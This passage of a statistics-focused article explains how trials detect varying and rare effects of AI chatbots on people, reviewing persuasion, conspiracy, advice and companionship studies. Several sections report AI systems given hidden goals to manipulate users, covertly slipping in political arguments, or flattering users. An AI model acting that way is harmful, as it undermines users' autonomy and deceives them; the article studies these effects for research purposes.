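Participants' earlier answers narrow this range. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) explains this for covariates in general. If ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the upper limit falls from 54 to 32 points. It falls to 23 if researchers also assume that people who rate higher than expected without the AI don't tend to rate lower than expected with it. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) gives the formula for this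 last step. The assumption is often reasonable, but a trial that puts each person in only one condition can't test it.

These limits can still be useful. Kaji and Cao (2023), in *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, apply such limits to a welfare reform and find that the reform must have led a substantial share of workers to work more and a substantial share to work less. They also apply them to small loans for poor households and find them informative even where the average effects were not significant.

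A precise estimate of the average effect also limits how many people can have moved far, if nobody moved in the opposite direction. The interval for the hidden arguments about basic income had an upper limit of 0.069 SD, so if the arguments pushed nobody away, at most about 7% of people can have moved by a full SD. In *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, von Hippel and Schuetze (2025) make the general point that when the average benefit is near zero, any group that benefits must be small, or its benefit must be small, or harm to others must offset it. Their example is lithium, which does nothing for 99% of people but helps about two thirds of those with bipolar disorder, sometimes dramatically. Doctors can use it because they can identify whom to treat by diagnosis.

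### Why big changes are not big effects

A large change in a participant's rating doesn't show that the person is susceptible, because ratings also change without any treatment. With an SD of 27 and a correlation of 0.8 between the two ratings, changes in the control group have an SD of 17 points, and about 12% of its members move up by 20 points or more. If the AI adds exactly 2 points to everyone's rating, the share in the treated group is 15%. It would be wrong to call these people "highly persuadable", because the AI affected everyone equally.

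The control group shows how much change to expect anyway, so the useful comparison is between the spreads of change in the two groups. *Different components of cognitive-behavioral therapy affect specific cognitive mechanisms* estimates the SD of individual effects with this formula:

$$SD_{effects} = \sqrt{SD_{treated}^2 - SD_{control}^2}$$

If 5% of people move 40 points, the changes have an SD of 19.2 in the AI group and 17.1 in the control group, and the formula correctly gives 8.7 for the SD of the effects. But with 200 people per group, the estimate is so noisy that the 95% interval for the variance of the effects would run from about −16 to 168, which includes zero.

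### Comparing the spread of outcomes

Researchers can apply the same idea to the final ratings. If the AI moves everyone equally, the ratings shift but their spread stays the same. If effects differ, the variance in the AI group becomes

$$\text{Var}(Y(1)) = \text{Var}(Y(0)) + \text{Var}(\text{effect}) + 2\,\text{Cov}(Y(0), \text{effect})$$

When 5% of people move 40 points, the variance of the effects is 0.05 × 0.95 × 40², or 76. The control group's variance is 27², or 729. If the effect on people is unrelated to the rating they would otherwise have given, the two variances add up to 805, about 10% more than the control group's. With ratings that roughly follow a bell curve, a trial needs about 3,200 people per arm to detect this increase with 80% power, slightly more than the 2,860 it needs to detect the 2-point average effect. If the trial adjusts for an earlier rating that has a correlation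 of 0.8 with the final one, and compares the spread that remains, it needs about 500 per arm.

The assumption about the last term is doubtful here. On a scale that ends at 100, only people who would otherwise rate 60 or below can move up 40 points. If their ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 60, they average 30, while the whole group averages about 50. The AI raises them from 20 points below the average to 20 points above it, so the overall variance hardly changes. Researchers using the test would then miss the pattern however many people took part, unless they compared people with similar earlier ratings.

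The variance in outcomes can even fall when a treatment affects people differently. Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed a trial of online therapy for depression, with 210 people at follow-up, in *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects Using Analysis and Meta-analysis*. Depression scores had an SD of 11.2 in the therapy group and 13.5 in the control group (P about 0.06 for the difference). The therapy helped severely depressed people most, which brought scores closer together. Adjusting for initial severity reduced the difference in variance between the groups from 56 to 21, so severity seems to explain much of it. Mills and colleagues warn that a single trial has little power to detect differences in variance unless it is very large, and recommend pooling trials.

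*On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* (Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller, 2020) pooled 169 trials with 58,687 patients. Antidepressants reduced symptoms by only about 2 points more than placebo on a common scale. The SD of patients' changes was almost identical with the drugs and with placebo, at a ratio of 1.01 (95% interval 1.00 to 1.02). This is evidence against the view of many psychiatrists that the small average hides large benefits for some patients. Effects could still vary widely, but only if patients who would improve more on placebo tend to gain less from the drug. For effects to have an SD of 6.5 points, the correlation between improvement on placebo and the drug's added benefit would have to be about −0.42, which Volkmann and colleagues consider unlikely.

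Differences in spread may also have causes other than the treatment affecting people differently. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* lists uneven dropout and properties of the measurement scale as possible causes, and treats extra variance as a reason to look further rather than proof. In a review of 208 medical trials, *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* found significantly unequal variances in only 19%, and the treated group's variance was on average lower than the control group's.

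### Comparing whole distributions

A change that affects only one part of the scale may not show up in the average or the variance. Researchers can instead compare the groups at every *quantile*, such as the rating that 10% of people fall below, the median, and the rating that 90% fall below. *Causal Inference* (2025) defines the *quantile treatment effect* as the gap between the groups at the same quantile.

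If the treatment raises everyone's rating by 2 points, the gap between the treatment and control groups is 2 points at every quantile. If it instead raises the ratings of a random 5% of people by 40 points, and ratings follow a bell curve, the gap is 0.8 points at the 10th percentile, 1.5 at the median and 3.8 at the 90th percentile. The uneven gaps suggest that effects differ between people. But none of these gaps is close to 40 points, because the few people whose ratings rose are mixed in with many who would have given high ratings anyway.

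A quantile gap can differ from the effect on the people at that quantile. If the AI moves 100 people from 30 to 70 and another 100 from 70 to 30, the distributions with and without the AI are identical, so every gap is zero. According to *Estimating Treatment Effects in Panel Data Without Parallel Trends* (2026), researchers can interpret the gaps as individual effects only under strong assumptions, such as the assumption that the treatment doesn't change anyone's rank.

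Comparing the two groups' distributions can still show that the AI changed some people's ratings. If the share of people rating above 70 is 3 percentage points higher in the AI group than in the control group, the AI must have lifted at least 3% of people past 70. The largest minimum found this way is about 3% both when 5% of people move 40 points and when everyone moves 2 points, although the true shares of people who moved are 5% and 100%.

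Large changes are easier to spot when researchers have earlier ratings. If earlier and later ratings have a correlation of 0.8, about 1% of the control group would move up by 40 points or more by chance. That share would be 1.3% if the AI moved everyone 2 points, and 3.4% if it moved 5% of people 40 points. Detecting the rise from 1% to 3.4% takes roughly 550 people per arm, if researchers fixed the cutoff in advance.

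### Comparing groups chosen in advance

None of these methods identifies who was affected. To find out, researchers need a moderator, which is a characteristic measured before the treatment, such as age or experience with AI. Kelly and colleagues advise choosing moderators in advance and testing the interaction, which here is the difference between the treatment's effects in two groups of people.

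Testing each group separately is a common mistake. In a Tennessee experiment on class size that von Hippel and Schuetze discuss, small classes raised reading scores by 0.31 SD among black pupils and 0.15 SD among white pupils. Many researchers concluded that black pupils gained more, but the difference between the two effects was not significant (P = 0.12). The error is worse when one group's effect is significant and the other's isn't, because a smaller group can miss significance with the same effect. The research-methods blog Data Colada lists this mistake as one reason so many undersized studies appear to find interactions.

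Detecting an interaction, meaning a difference in effect between groups, usually takes many more people than detecting the average effect. If each of two groups has half of the participants, each group's effect is estimated from half of the data, so the estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate. The variances add when one group's estimate is subtracted from the other's, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting one half that size takes 16 times as many.

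The penalty grows when one group is small. For a subgroup that makes up a share $q$ of the participants, the number needed per arm is

$$n \approx \frac{15.7 \times SD^2}{\text{difference}^2} \times \frac{1}{q(1-q)}$$

The table applies this to a scale with an SD of 27. Detecting an average effect of 5 points takes 460 people per arm.

| Subgroup's share of participants | $1/(q(1-q))$ | People per arm to detect a 5-point difference | People per arm to detect a 2.5-point difference |
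|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1,830 | 7,300 |
| 20% | 6.3 | 2,860 | 11,400 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 5,090 | 20,300 |
| 5% | 21.1 | 9,640 | 38,600 |

Andrew Gelman explains the factor of 16 in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). He assumes a fairly stable effect, such as 25 in one group and 15 in the other, so the average is 20 and the difference is 10. A trial with 80% power to detect that average has only 10% power to detect the difference. If the estimated difference is statistically significant, it will on average be more than three times too large.

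The multiple isn't always 16. If the effect is 40 in one half and zero in the other, the difference is twice the average effect and detecting it takes no extra people. Kelly and colleagues tell researchers to expect to need about four times the sample, which is right only if the difference is as large as the average effect. Most differences are probably smaller than that. Von Hippel and Schuetze report that the median published interaction in psychology is 0.05 SD. Detecting one that small would take about 25,000 people per arm, even with two equal groups.

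Published interactions also replicate less often than main effects: about one in five did in four large replication projects, compared with half of main effects. The psychologist Lee Cronbach urged colleagues in 1957 to match treatments to people, but by 1975 he had concluded that successive studies of the same treatment kept finding different interactions.

#### When the group is known

A trial needs far fewer people to detect a large effect when researchers can identify the group it falls on. Suppose the 5% who move 40 points are the people with a condition that the researchers recorded at the start. Detecting a 40-point effect takes about 8 such people per arm, so a trial of 160 people per arm would include enough of them. A trial that recruited only people with the condition would need about 16 participants in total. Detecting the same effect as a 2-point average takes nearly 3,000 people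 per arm.

A small average effect doesn't justify failing to check groups that there is good reason to worry about. If the effect on such a group is as large as feared, a trial can detect it with relatively few participants. Modest differences between groups are hard to detect, and so is a large effect on susceptible people if nobody measured who was susceptible.

### Searching for subgroups with machine learning

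Researchers who don't know which characteristics matter can let an algorithm search. A widely used method is the *causal forest*, which Stefan Wager and Susan Athey published in 2018. It works roughly as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a random part of the participants and divides it into two halves.
2. In one half, it tries splitting people by each recorded characteristic, such as "under 30" or "uses AI daily", and keeps the split that makes the effects on the two sides differ most.
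3. It splits the resulting groups again in the same way until they are small. The result is a *tree*.
4. It uses the other half to estimate the effect in each final group, so the people who determined the groups don't also determine the estimates.
5. It repeats all this thousands of times with different random parts of the data.
6. To predict the effect for a given person, it compares treated and untreated people who often landed in the same final group as that person.

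Other methods predict each person's outcome with and without the AI and take the difference. With every method, the prediction is an average for people with the same recorded characteristics, so two people with identical records get identical predictions, even if the AI changes one person's score by 40 points and the other's not at all.

Suppose an algorithm flags 20% of people as susceptible, and this group contains 60% of those who move 40 points. That would be a good result for a questionnaire. But only 15% of the flagged people move 40 points, so the group's average effect is 6 points, compared with 1 point among everyone else. Because the prediction is imperfect, the difference between the two groups is 5 points instead of 40, and confirming it takes 2,860 people per arm.

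Groups found by a search need confirmation because chance tends to inflate their estimated effects, as it does for the best of many prompts. *Adaptive Experiments Toward Learning Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2023) calls this problem the winner's curse. Splitting the data inside each tree reduces it, but researchers still choose which characteristics to enter, which settings to use and which striking group to report. A sound check is to fix the prediction rule, recruit new people and test whether the effect is larger among those the rule flags. Ideally, the new people come from a different population, since the rule may work only in the one where it was developed.

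### What a subgroup of 28 can support

In *I followed what felt right, not what I was told*, Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI conversations help people recognize *ableism*, or prejudice against disabled people. They analyzed data from 160 Americans, 40 in each of four groups. Three groups chatted with an AI playing a disabled character. A private "coach" suggested biased remarks to one of these groups and inclusive remarks to another, while the third had no coach. The fourth group read a training text. Everyone rated short scenarios, some ableist and some neutral, before and after the chat or reading.

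The researchers also used regressions with interaction terms to explore whether personal characteristics changed the results. Of the 160 people, the 28 who had a close relative with a disability improved more at recognizing the emotional harm in ableist scenarios (P = 0.034). For neutral scenarios, the effect of the conditions seemed to depend on having such a relative (P = 0.049). The result for telling the two kinds of scenario apart was not quite significant (P = 0.061).

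The first result, as the paper describes it, is about how much people changed, whether or not the AI caused the change. People with disabled relatives might have improved more in any condition, including the reading group. Only the second result is clearly about how the AI's effect differed between people.

If the 28 were spread evenly, each condition had seven of them. A comparison of two conditions would then have 80% power only if their effects differed by at least about 1.65 SD, which is several times the size of almost any effect that trials of AI users have found. With so little power, a significant estimate will greatly exaggerate any realistic difference.

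Five characteristics and six main outcomes also make 30 possible tests, of which one or two would be significant by chance. The paper reports five P values below 0.05 for these characteristics. The smallest, 0.003, is for people who are comfortable with differing perspectives. If the P values are uncorrected and there were 30 tests, none would remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

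The non-significant results are no more informative. Taheri and colleagues report that being disabled did not change the effects, and conclude that effects were "broadly consistent across participant groups". But only 12 participants were disabled, about three per condition, so among them the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about 2.4 standard deviations between two conditions.

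The paper also reports that the spread of several outcomes differed between conditions, which could mean the coaching affected people differently. But the published standard errors can't all be right if the combined score is the average of the scores for ableist and neutral scenarios. In three of the four conditions, the standard error for the combined score on one of the two questions is larger than the average of the standard errors for ableist and neutral scenarios.

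Taheri and colleagues label these analyses exploratory, but the analyses provide a sensible hypothesis for a new trial. A trial with two conditions would need about 1,400 people to test for a 0.3 SD difference in the effect between people with and without disabled relatives, if it recruited equal numbers of both. It would need about 2,400 if it didn't balance the two groups and 17.5% of participants had a disabled relative.

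### Measuring susceptibility directly

When no recorded characteristic predicts who is susceptible, researchers can test each person in both conditions many times. Suppose each participant discusses ten issues with a persuasive AI and ten with a neutral one, in random order. If each rating has a random error of 16 points after adjustment for the earlier rating, the standard error of each person's average effect is about 7 points. Someone whom the AI reliably moves by 40 points would stand out clearly.

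Researchers could then check whether the people who moved most on the first half of the issues also moved most on the second half. If they did, susceptibility would be a lasting trait, and it would be worth finding out what these people have in common. If they didn't, large movements would depend more on the issue or the occasion, and a search for vulnerable kinds of people would fail. Carry-over between conditions would be a bigger problem in a study of, say, months of companion chatbot use than in a study of short conversations.

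## What have trials found about who is affected most?

In the conspiracy-belief trials by Costello and colleagues, AI changed the beliefs of the most persuadable quarter of participants more than twice as much as those of the least persuadable quarter. But politics, religion, race and age did not reliably predict how much someone's beliefs would change. Researchers could cite the first result as evidence that averages are misleading and the second as evidence that persuasion affects most groups about equally.

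### Two views of small averages

The political scientist Alexander Coppock is a leading defender of the first view. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck reported 59 experiments that tested 49 campaign advertisements on about 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement moved ratings of a candidate by about 0.05 of a step on a five-point scale, which is as much as eight weeks of hidden arguments moved views on basic income.

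Coppock and his colleagues found similarly small effects among Democrats, Republicans and independents, inside and outside battleground states, and for attack and promotional advertisements. They looked for but didn't find evidence that advertisements work well on some people and backfire on others, which is a popular explanation for such small averages. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock argues more broadly that people on opposite sides of an issue respond to the same information by moving in the same direction, by roughly the same amount.

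"Similarly small" refers to the absolute size of the effects. If Democrats moved 0.08 of a step and Republicans 0.02, both effects would be small, even though one would be four times the other. The advertising experiments are good evidence against large effects that cancel out. They are weaker evidence about the ratios between small effects, or about differences unrelated to party or place.

Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021), in *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution*, assume that most treatment effects differ between people and settings. If so, researchers who repeat a study on a different sample should expect a different result, and much of the apparent replication crisis is ordinary variation that nobody sampled or measured systematically. In an earlier essay, *To Change the World, Behavioral Intervention Research Will Need to Get Serious*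 (2020), the same researchers argued that the unscientific samples common in their field can't give reliable estimates of an intervention's real-world impact. They also objected to talking about its "true effect" without qualification.

The psychologist Niall Bolger, interviewed for the Association for Psychological Science's *When One Size Doesn't Fit All*, warned that one intervention can have strong effects on some people, none on others and the opposite effect on a few. He complained that handbooks of experimental psychology acknowledge such differences and then "treat them as noise". *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* makes a similar argument about online campaigns. Because they target particular groups, an average over all voters may miss the effect on those groups. The paper cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigning had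 no average effect on turnout but affected subgroups differently.

Critics worry that when the average effect is disappointing, researchers can always find a subgroup that seems to benefit. *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results* describes a shift toward subgroups in research on growth mindset, the belief that people can develop their abilities. Proponents once claimed large gains for students overall, but now emphasize the groups and circumstances in which the intervention appears to work best. New trials can show whether this shift is scientific progress or a retreat from the original claim, if researchers name the groups in advance.

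### People who disagree at the start

The clearest subgroup difference in AI persuasion is between people who initially agree with the AI and people who don't. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations moved participants 9.4 scale points on average, but moved those who initially disagreed 15.2 points. If half of the participants disagreed, the others moved about 3.6 points on average.

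Much of this gap may come from the scale. Suppose the AI closes a fifth of the distance between a person's rating and 100. Someone at 25 moves 15 points and someone at 75 moves 5, so the two are equally persuadable if researchers measure the share of the distance closed, but not if they count points. The conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be most persuasive raised the effect by 69% overall and by 74% among people who disagreed, so more persuasive AI seems to have increased both effects by about the same proportion.

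Initial disagreement also depends on the issue and the side the AI argues, so it isn't a lasting trait. The same person may disagree with an AI about rent controls and agree with it about nuclear power. A campaign can use the 15.2-point figure to see where it can gain most on a given issue, but not to identify a vulnerable kind of person.

The covert-persuasion trial shows how hard it is to tell whether an effect depends on the person or on the argument, because the chatbot argued against basic income to its supporters and for it to its opponents. In an analysis that Velez and colleagues chose after seeing the data, one overt conversation moved supporters by 0.42 SD and opponents by 0.22 SD. Eight weeks of hidden arguments instead had a larger effect on opponents (0.057 SD) than on supporters (0.022 SD).

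By a rough calculation, the first gap is more than three standard errors and is probably real, while the second is less than one and may well be due to chance. The first gap may exist because supporters are easier to move or because the arguments against basic income are stronger. Results from people who began neutral could help distinguish these explanations, because the researchers chose at random which way to push them, but the covert group had only 99 such people.

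### What small gains from personalization mean

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring arguments to the participant. In the simplest, the model's instructions included the participant's initial rating and written explanation. In the second, they trained models on conversations together with nine further details, such as age and party. In the third, they trained another model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. The average gain was only 0.43 scale points, and no method gained more than 1 point in any of the trials.

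Personalization can fail to help even when people differ in how easily they are persuaded, because it helps only if *different arguments* work best on different people. If some people are easy to persuade with any argument, knowing who they are doesn't make the AI more persuasive. The table shows three invented cases, each with two groups of equal size and two arguments.

| Invented case | Effect on group A (first argument, second argument) | Effect on group B (first, second) | Same argument for everyone | Better argument for each group | Gain |
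|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group is easier to persuade | 20, 20 | 2, 2 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| The groups differ slightly in which argument works better | 12, 10 | 10, 12 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Each group responds to only one argument | 20, 0 | 0, 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

*Effects in scale points.*

A gain of 0.43 points is good evidence against the third case, at least for the information and methods the researchers used, but it is not evidence against the first, in which one group is ten times as persuadable as the other.

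The gain may also be small because the comparison group already got some personalization. In a seven-turn conversation, people explain what they think and the AI responds, so giving the model their views beforehand adds only what they wouldn't have said anyway. Personal details can be much more useful in a single written message, because the reader can't reply. This may partly explain why Matz and colleagues (2024), as described by Akbulut and colleagues, found messages matched to readers' psychological profiles clearly more influential than generic ones. This is only a guess, because the trials also differ in topics and outcomes.

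Personalization has had mixed effects outside persuasion too. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial of relationship advice, people felt about equally close to all three versions of the chatbot. The average closeness score was about 4.2, and the version that knew users' survey answers scored 0.06 points higher than the ordinary one, with an interval from about −0.20 to 0.32. But its users ended up 0.30 points more comfortable asking human experts for advice than users of the ordinary chatbot. The version with a memory had no such effect. Results for one kind of personalization may therefore not apply to another.

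### Large changes in conspiracy beliefs

Two treatments can have nearly the same average effect but differ in how many people they change a lot. In the first trial by Costello and colleagues, with 1,092 people, an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on average, and one that argued for it raised belief by 13.6. But 16% of people who talked to the AI arguing against the theory moved at least 40 points towards its side, compared with 7% of those who talked to the AI arguing for it. Arguing against the theory changed fewer people's beliefs than arguing for it, but those people changed more, abandoning the theory more fully.

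Costello and colleagues noticed this pattern after seeing the data, but it appeared again in later trials. They suggest that the truth may have an advantage when people change their minds a lot, even though it had none on average.

The scale explains some of the difference, because participants started at 55 on average and belief had more room to fall than to rise. The published effect sizes imply that starting ratings had an SD of about 11 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about a third of people started above 60 and could not rise by 40 points, and about a tenth started below 40 and could not fall by that much. Among people with enough room, about 18% would have moved at least 40 points with debunking and 10% with promotion, which is a smaller gap than the 16% and 7% among all participants.

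Some people would have moved 40 points by chance, so neither percentage is the share of people whom the AI moved that far. The trials didn't measure how many, because they had no group without a persuasive conversation. They left one out because earlier trials had found almost no average change in such groups. But the *difference* between the two percentages is still informative, because people were assigned at random.

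Costello and colleagues pooled all four trials and used a causal forest, the tree-based search described earlier, to find out whose beliefs changed most. They measured the "swing", the gap between belief after hearing the AI argue for a theory and belief after hearing it argue against it. The estimated swing was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of people and 39.1 points in the most movable quarter.

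| Characteristic | Difference in the swing (scale points) |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI, per SD | +5.4 |
| Frequency of AI use | −4.2 |
| Education | −1.6 (P = 0.042) |
| Politics, religiosity, race, age | No reliable difference |

Women also moved about 4 points further than men when the AI argued against a theory, but not reliably further when it argued for one.

These results partly support both views. Even the least movable quarter moved substantially in the direction the AI argued, and the groups that campaigns usually target showed similar effects, as Coppock would predict. But a twofold difference between quarters is large enough to matter, and a trial that recorded only party and age would have missed it. The swing varied about as much between theories as between people, from 38.7 points for the claim that the September 11 attacks were an "inside job" to 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51.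 Because participants chose their own theory, some of that gap may reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

### Trust in AI and experience with it

Trust is the most promising moderator so far, because it is plausible and the difference was in the same direction in two very different trials. In the covert-persuasion trial, the hidden arguments moved people who trusted the service by 0.060 SD and those who didn't by 0.021 SD, but the difference was far from significant (P = 0.38).

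If that P value is two-sided, the standard error of the gap is about 0.044 SD, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.13 SD. The trial could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.12 SD or larger, which is more than three times the average effect of the hidden arguments. If trust had the same proportional influence here as in the conspiracy trials, people with high and low trust would differ by only about 0.01 SD, and detecting that would take more than 300,000 people. The trial therefore can't show whether trust matters for hidden persuasion.

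Velez and colleagues also found larger effects among the service's heaviest users in the first four weeks, and among people who had reported *moderate* use of AI before the study. It isn't obvious how these two findings fit together. The researchers examined 17 subgroups, most of which were indistinguishable from each other. With so many tests, one false positive would be unsurprising.

People whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more arguments but moved no further. An increase of one SD in predicted exposure changed the effect by −0.003 SD (interval −0.045 to 0.038). If each persuasive conversation had added the same amount, the third of people with the most predicted openings should have moved about 0.03 SD further than the third with the fewest. The published interval is consistent with a difference between those thirds of about −0.10 to 0.08 SD, a range that includes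 0.03. The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that more hidden arguments persuade people more, but it is weak evidence against it.

Three trials have now asked whether frequent users of AI respond differently.

| Trial | What the AI did | Result for frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Argued for or against a conspiracy theory | Moved less |
| Velez and colleagues | Slipped in arguments about basic income | Larger effect among the heaviest users of the service and among moderate users of AI in general |
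| Conlon and Schwardmann | Gave flattering advice on decisions | Moved further from their initial leaning (P = 0.02) |

The first and third rows may be compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users expect flattery and discount it, so they get more from the counterarguments the chatbot still includes. Perhaps they also discount an AI that argues too eagerly for a conspiracy theory. If so, inexperienced users are more at risk from both, although many people worry more about heavy users. But nobody randomly assigned experience with AI, and weekly users differ from other people in many ways.

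### Different subjects and countries

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two health supplements. One of three groups turned over cards with one-sided information. The other two discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one side. For one of these two groups, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt.

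The table shows how many people switched to the side the cards or the AI favored, among those who initially disagreed with it. The percentages come from the published counts.

| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Compared with the cards, the manipulative AI added about 30 percentage points in finance, 18 in public policy and 9 in health. The gap between finance and health is nearly five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A safety test on one subject therefore can't replace a test on another.

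Still, the order of the subjects depends on the comparison. The manipulative AI changed more minds in health than in public policy (55% against 49%), but its advantage over the cards was smaller in health because the health cards worked so well. The researchers had presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards quoted analysts and the policy cards summarized search results. Participants also rated the health chatbot as more repetitive and less knowledgeable, and the researchers suspect that the model's built-in caution about medical topics made it duller. Because the cards and the model's behavior varied along with the subject, it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the subject itself.

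The evidence on countries is weaker. The researchers found significant differences between countries on every outcome, and most comparisons between India and the other two countries were significant. They conclude that findings from one country may not apply in another. But these tests pooled all three experimental groups, including the people who only saw cards. Suppose 50% of Indians and 30% of Britons would sign a petition whether they saw cards or talked to the AI. The countries would differ significantly even though the AI had no effect in either.

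A proper test would compare the gap between AI and cards across countries. For whether people switched sides on public policy, comparing India with the UK would leave about 150 to 180 people in each group. That comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 21 percentage points or more between the two countries' effects, which is larger than the manipulative AI's whole effect on that outcome. The conclusion about countries may be right, but the published tests don't establish it.

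An effect that is fairly uniform across decisions can also be significant in only some of them. Conlon and Schwardmann tested flattering advice on 30 decisions and found that it brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together in 10 of them, at a lenient significance cut-off of 0.10, and pushed them apart in one. If the true effect were 0.216 SD for every decision, a trial of this size would be expected to find about nine results in the first direction and almost none in the other, so these counts do not show that advice works on only a third of decisions. The researchers also compared objective with subjective decisions, moral with non-moral ones, strategic with non-strategic ones and complex with simple ones, and found no significant differences.

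### Advice that helps some and harms others

The best-known case of opposite effects comes from a business trial in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave a random half of 640 small-business owners access to a GPT-4 mentor through WhatsApp and gave the other half a standard business guide. Over five months, access to the mentor had no detectable average effect on revenue and profit.

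The average combined two opposite results. Businesses that had been doing well beforehand did just over 15% better with the AI, and those that had been doing poorly did about 8% worse. Both groups asked for advice, but an exploratory look at the messages suggested that the struggling owners asked about harder problems, for which general advice may help little or even do harm.

This result is much closer to what Bryan and colleagues have in mind than anything in the persuasion trials. The researchers measured performance before assigning the AI, so prior performance is a genuine moderator. The difference also has a plausible mechanism, because advice is useful only to someone who can tell good suggestions from bad ones and has the means to act on them. Someone hearing an argument for a policy needs to do much less. Coppock could therefore be right about persuasion even if the effects of advice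 vary widely.

One trial of this size is not enough to establish that the effect depends on earlier performance. With 640 people split in half by earlier performance, the smallest difference researchers can reliably detect between the effects in the two halves is about 0.44 SD, or somewhat less if they adjust for earlier profits. A statistically significant difference near that limit is likely to be an overestimate. Researchers should test the finding in a larger trial, specifying the same moderator in advance, particularly since governments and charities may want to offer such mentors to the owners who are struggling most.

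### Loneliness and heavy use

A different problem in trials of companionship is that the people who seem worst affected are often those who chose to use the chatbot most. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

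The first version of the paper reported some differences between these assigned conditions, but the revised version reports no significant effects of them on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. A simple comparison of two of the three formats, with about 327 people each, could reliably detect differences of 0.22 SD or more, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

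People who used the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes, whichever version they had. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, or a bad month may increase both loneliness and use. Participants who trusted the chatbot or felt drawn to it were more likely to become dependent, but this correlation doesn't establish cause either. Since everyone in the trial had a chatbot, it can't show whether having one helps or harms the average person.

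The relationship-advice trial has a similar gap. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot with each session. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure, which is the obvious explanation, but every group had five sessions, so the trial didn't compare people randomly assigned to more or fewer sessions.

To find out whether heavy use harms some people more than others, researchers would have to measure participants' loneliness and then randomly assign how much they use AI, for example by capping use for half of them. The trial of giving up AI assistants assigned use at random and found that quitting reduced loneliness, although a fifth of its participants were missing at the end. A larger such trial, with enough people who were already lonely, could test whether heavy use affects them most.

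## Can trials detect rare and severe harm?

A trial with a few thousand participants could show whether heavy chatbot use makes lonely people lonelier, because loneliness is common. Delusions and suicidal planning are far rarer, and the large persuasion trials provide almost no evidence about them. If a participant had developed a delusion a week after rating policy statements for Hackenburg and colleagues, the data would not show it.

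Replacing the policy statements with a well-being questionnaire wouldn't help much. If a chatbot caused a crisis in one person in 1,000, and the crisis lowered that person's score by 3 SD, the average would fall by only 0.003 SD. A simple trial would need about 1.7 million people per arm to detect that, so researchers have to count crises directly.

### Counting crises

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for a month and none has a crisis. If each person's risk is $p$, the probability of this is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. The 95% upper limit on the risk is therefore about 0.3%. With $n$ people and no events, the limit is roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Among 100 million users, a risk of 0.3% would mean 300,000 crises a month. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take a trial of 30,000 people with no crises.

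Some people would have a crisis even without using AI. Drug-safety researchers face the same problem, because some patients would become ill without the drug. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would have put the upper limit on the rate at 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected a few liver problems in this population even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size and another of 10,000.

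To plan a randomized trial of whether a chatbot raises the risk, researchers can use the same sample-size formula as for attitudes, with the average of $p(1-p)$ in the two arms as $SD^2$. For 80% power, it gives these numbers:

| Risk without the chatbot | Risk with it | People per arm | Expected crises in the two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7,800 | 8 and 23 |
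| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,400 | 78 and 118 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |

Showing that a risk has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 people per arm. Only about 70 of those 47,000 participants would be expected to have the harm, so a few missed or misdiagnosed cases could change the result. Asking people questions beforehand can cut the size of an attitude trial by more than half, but it helps little here because earlier answers rarely predict who will have a rare crisis.

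The trial would also have to run long enough for severe harm to develop. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a pattern that worries many clinicians, in which a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

### How many users show signs of a crisis?

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

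| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
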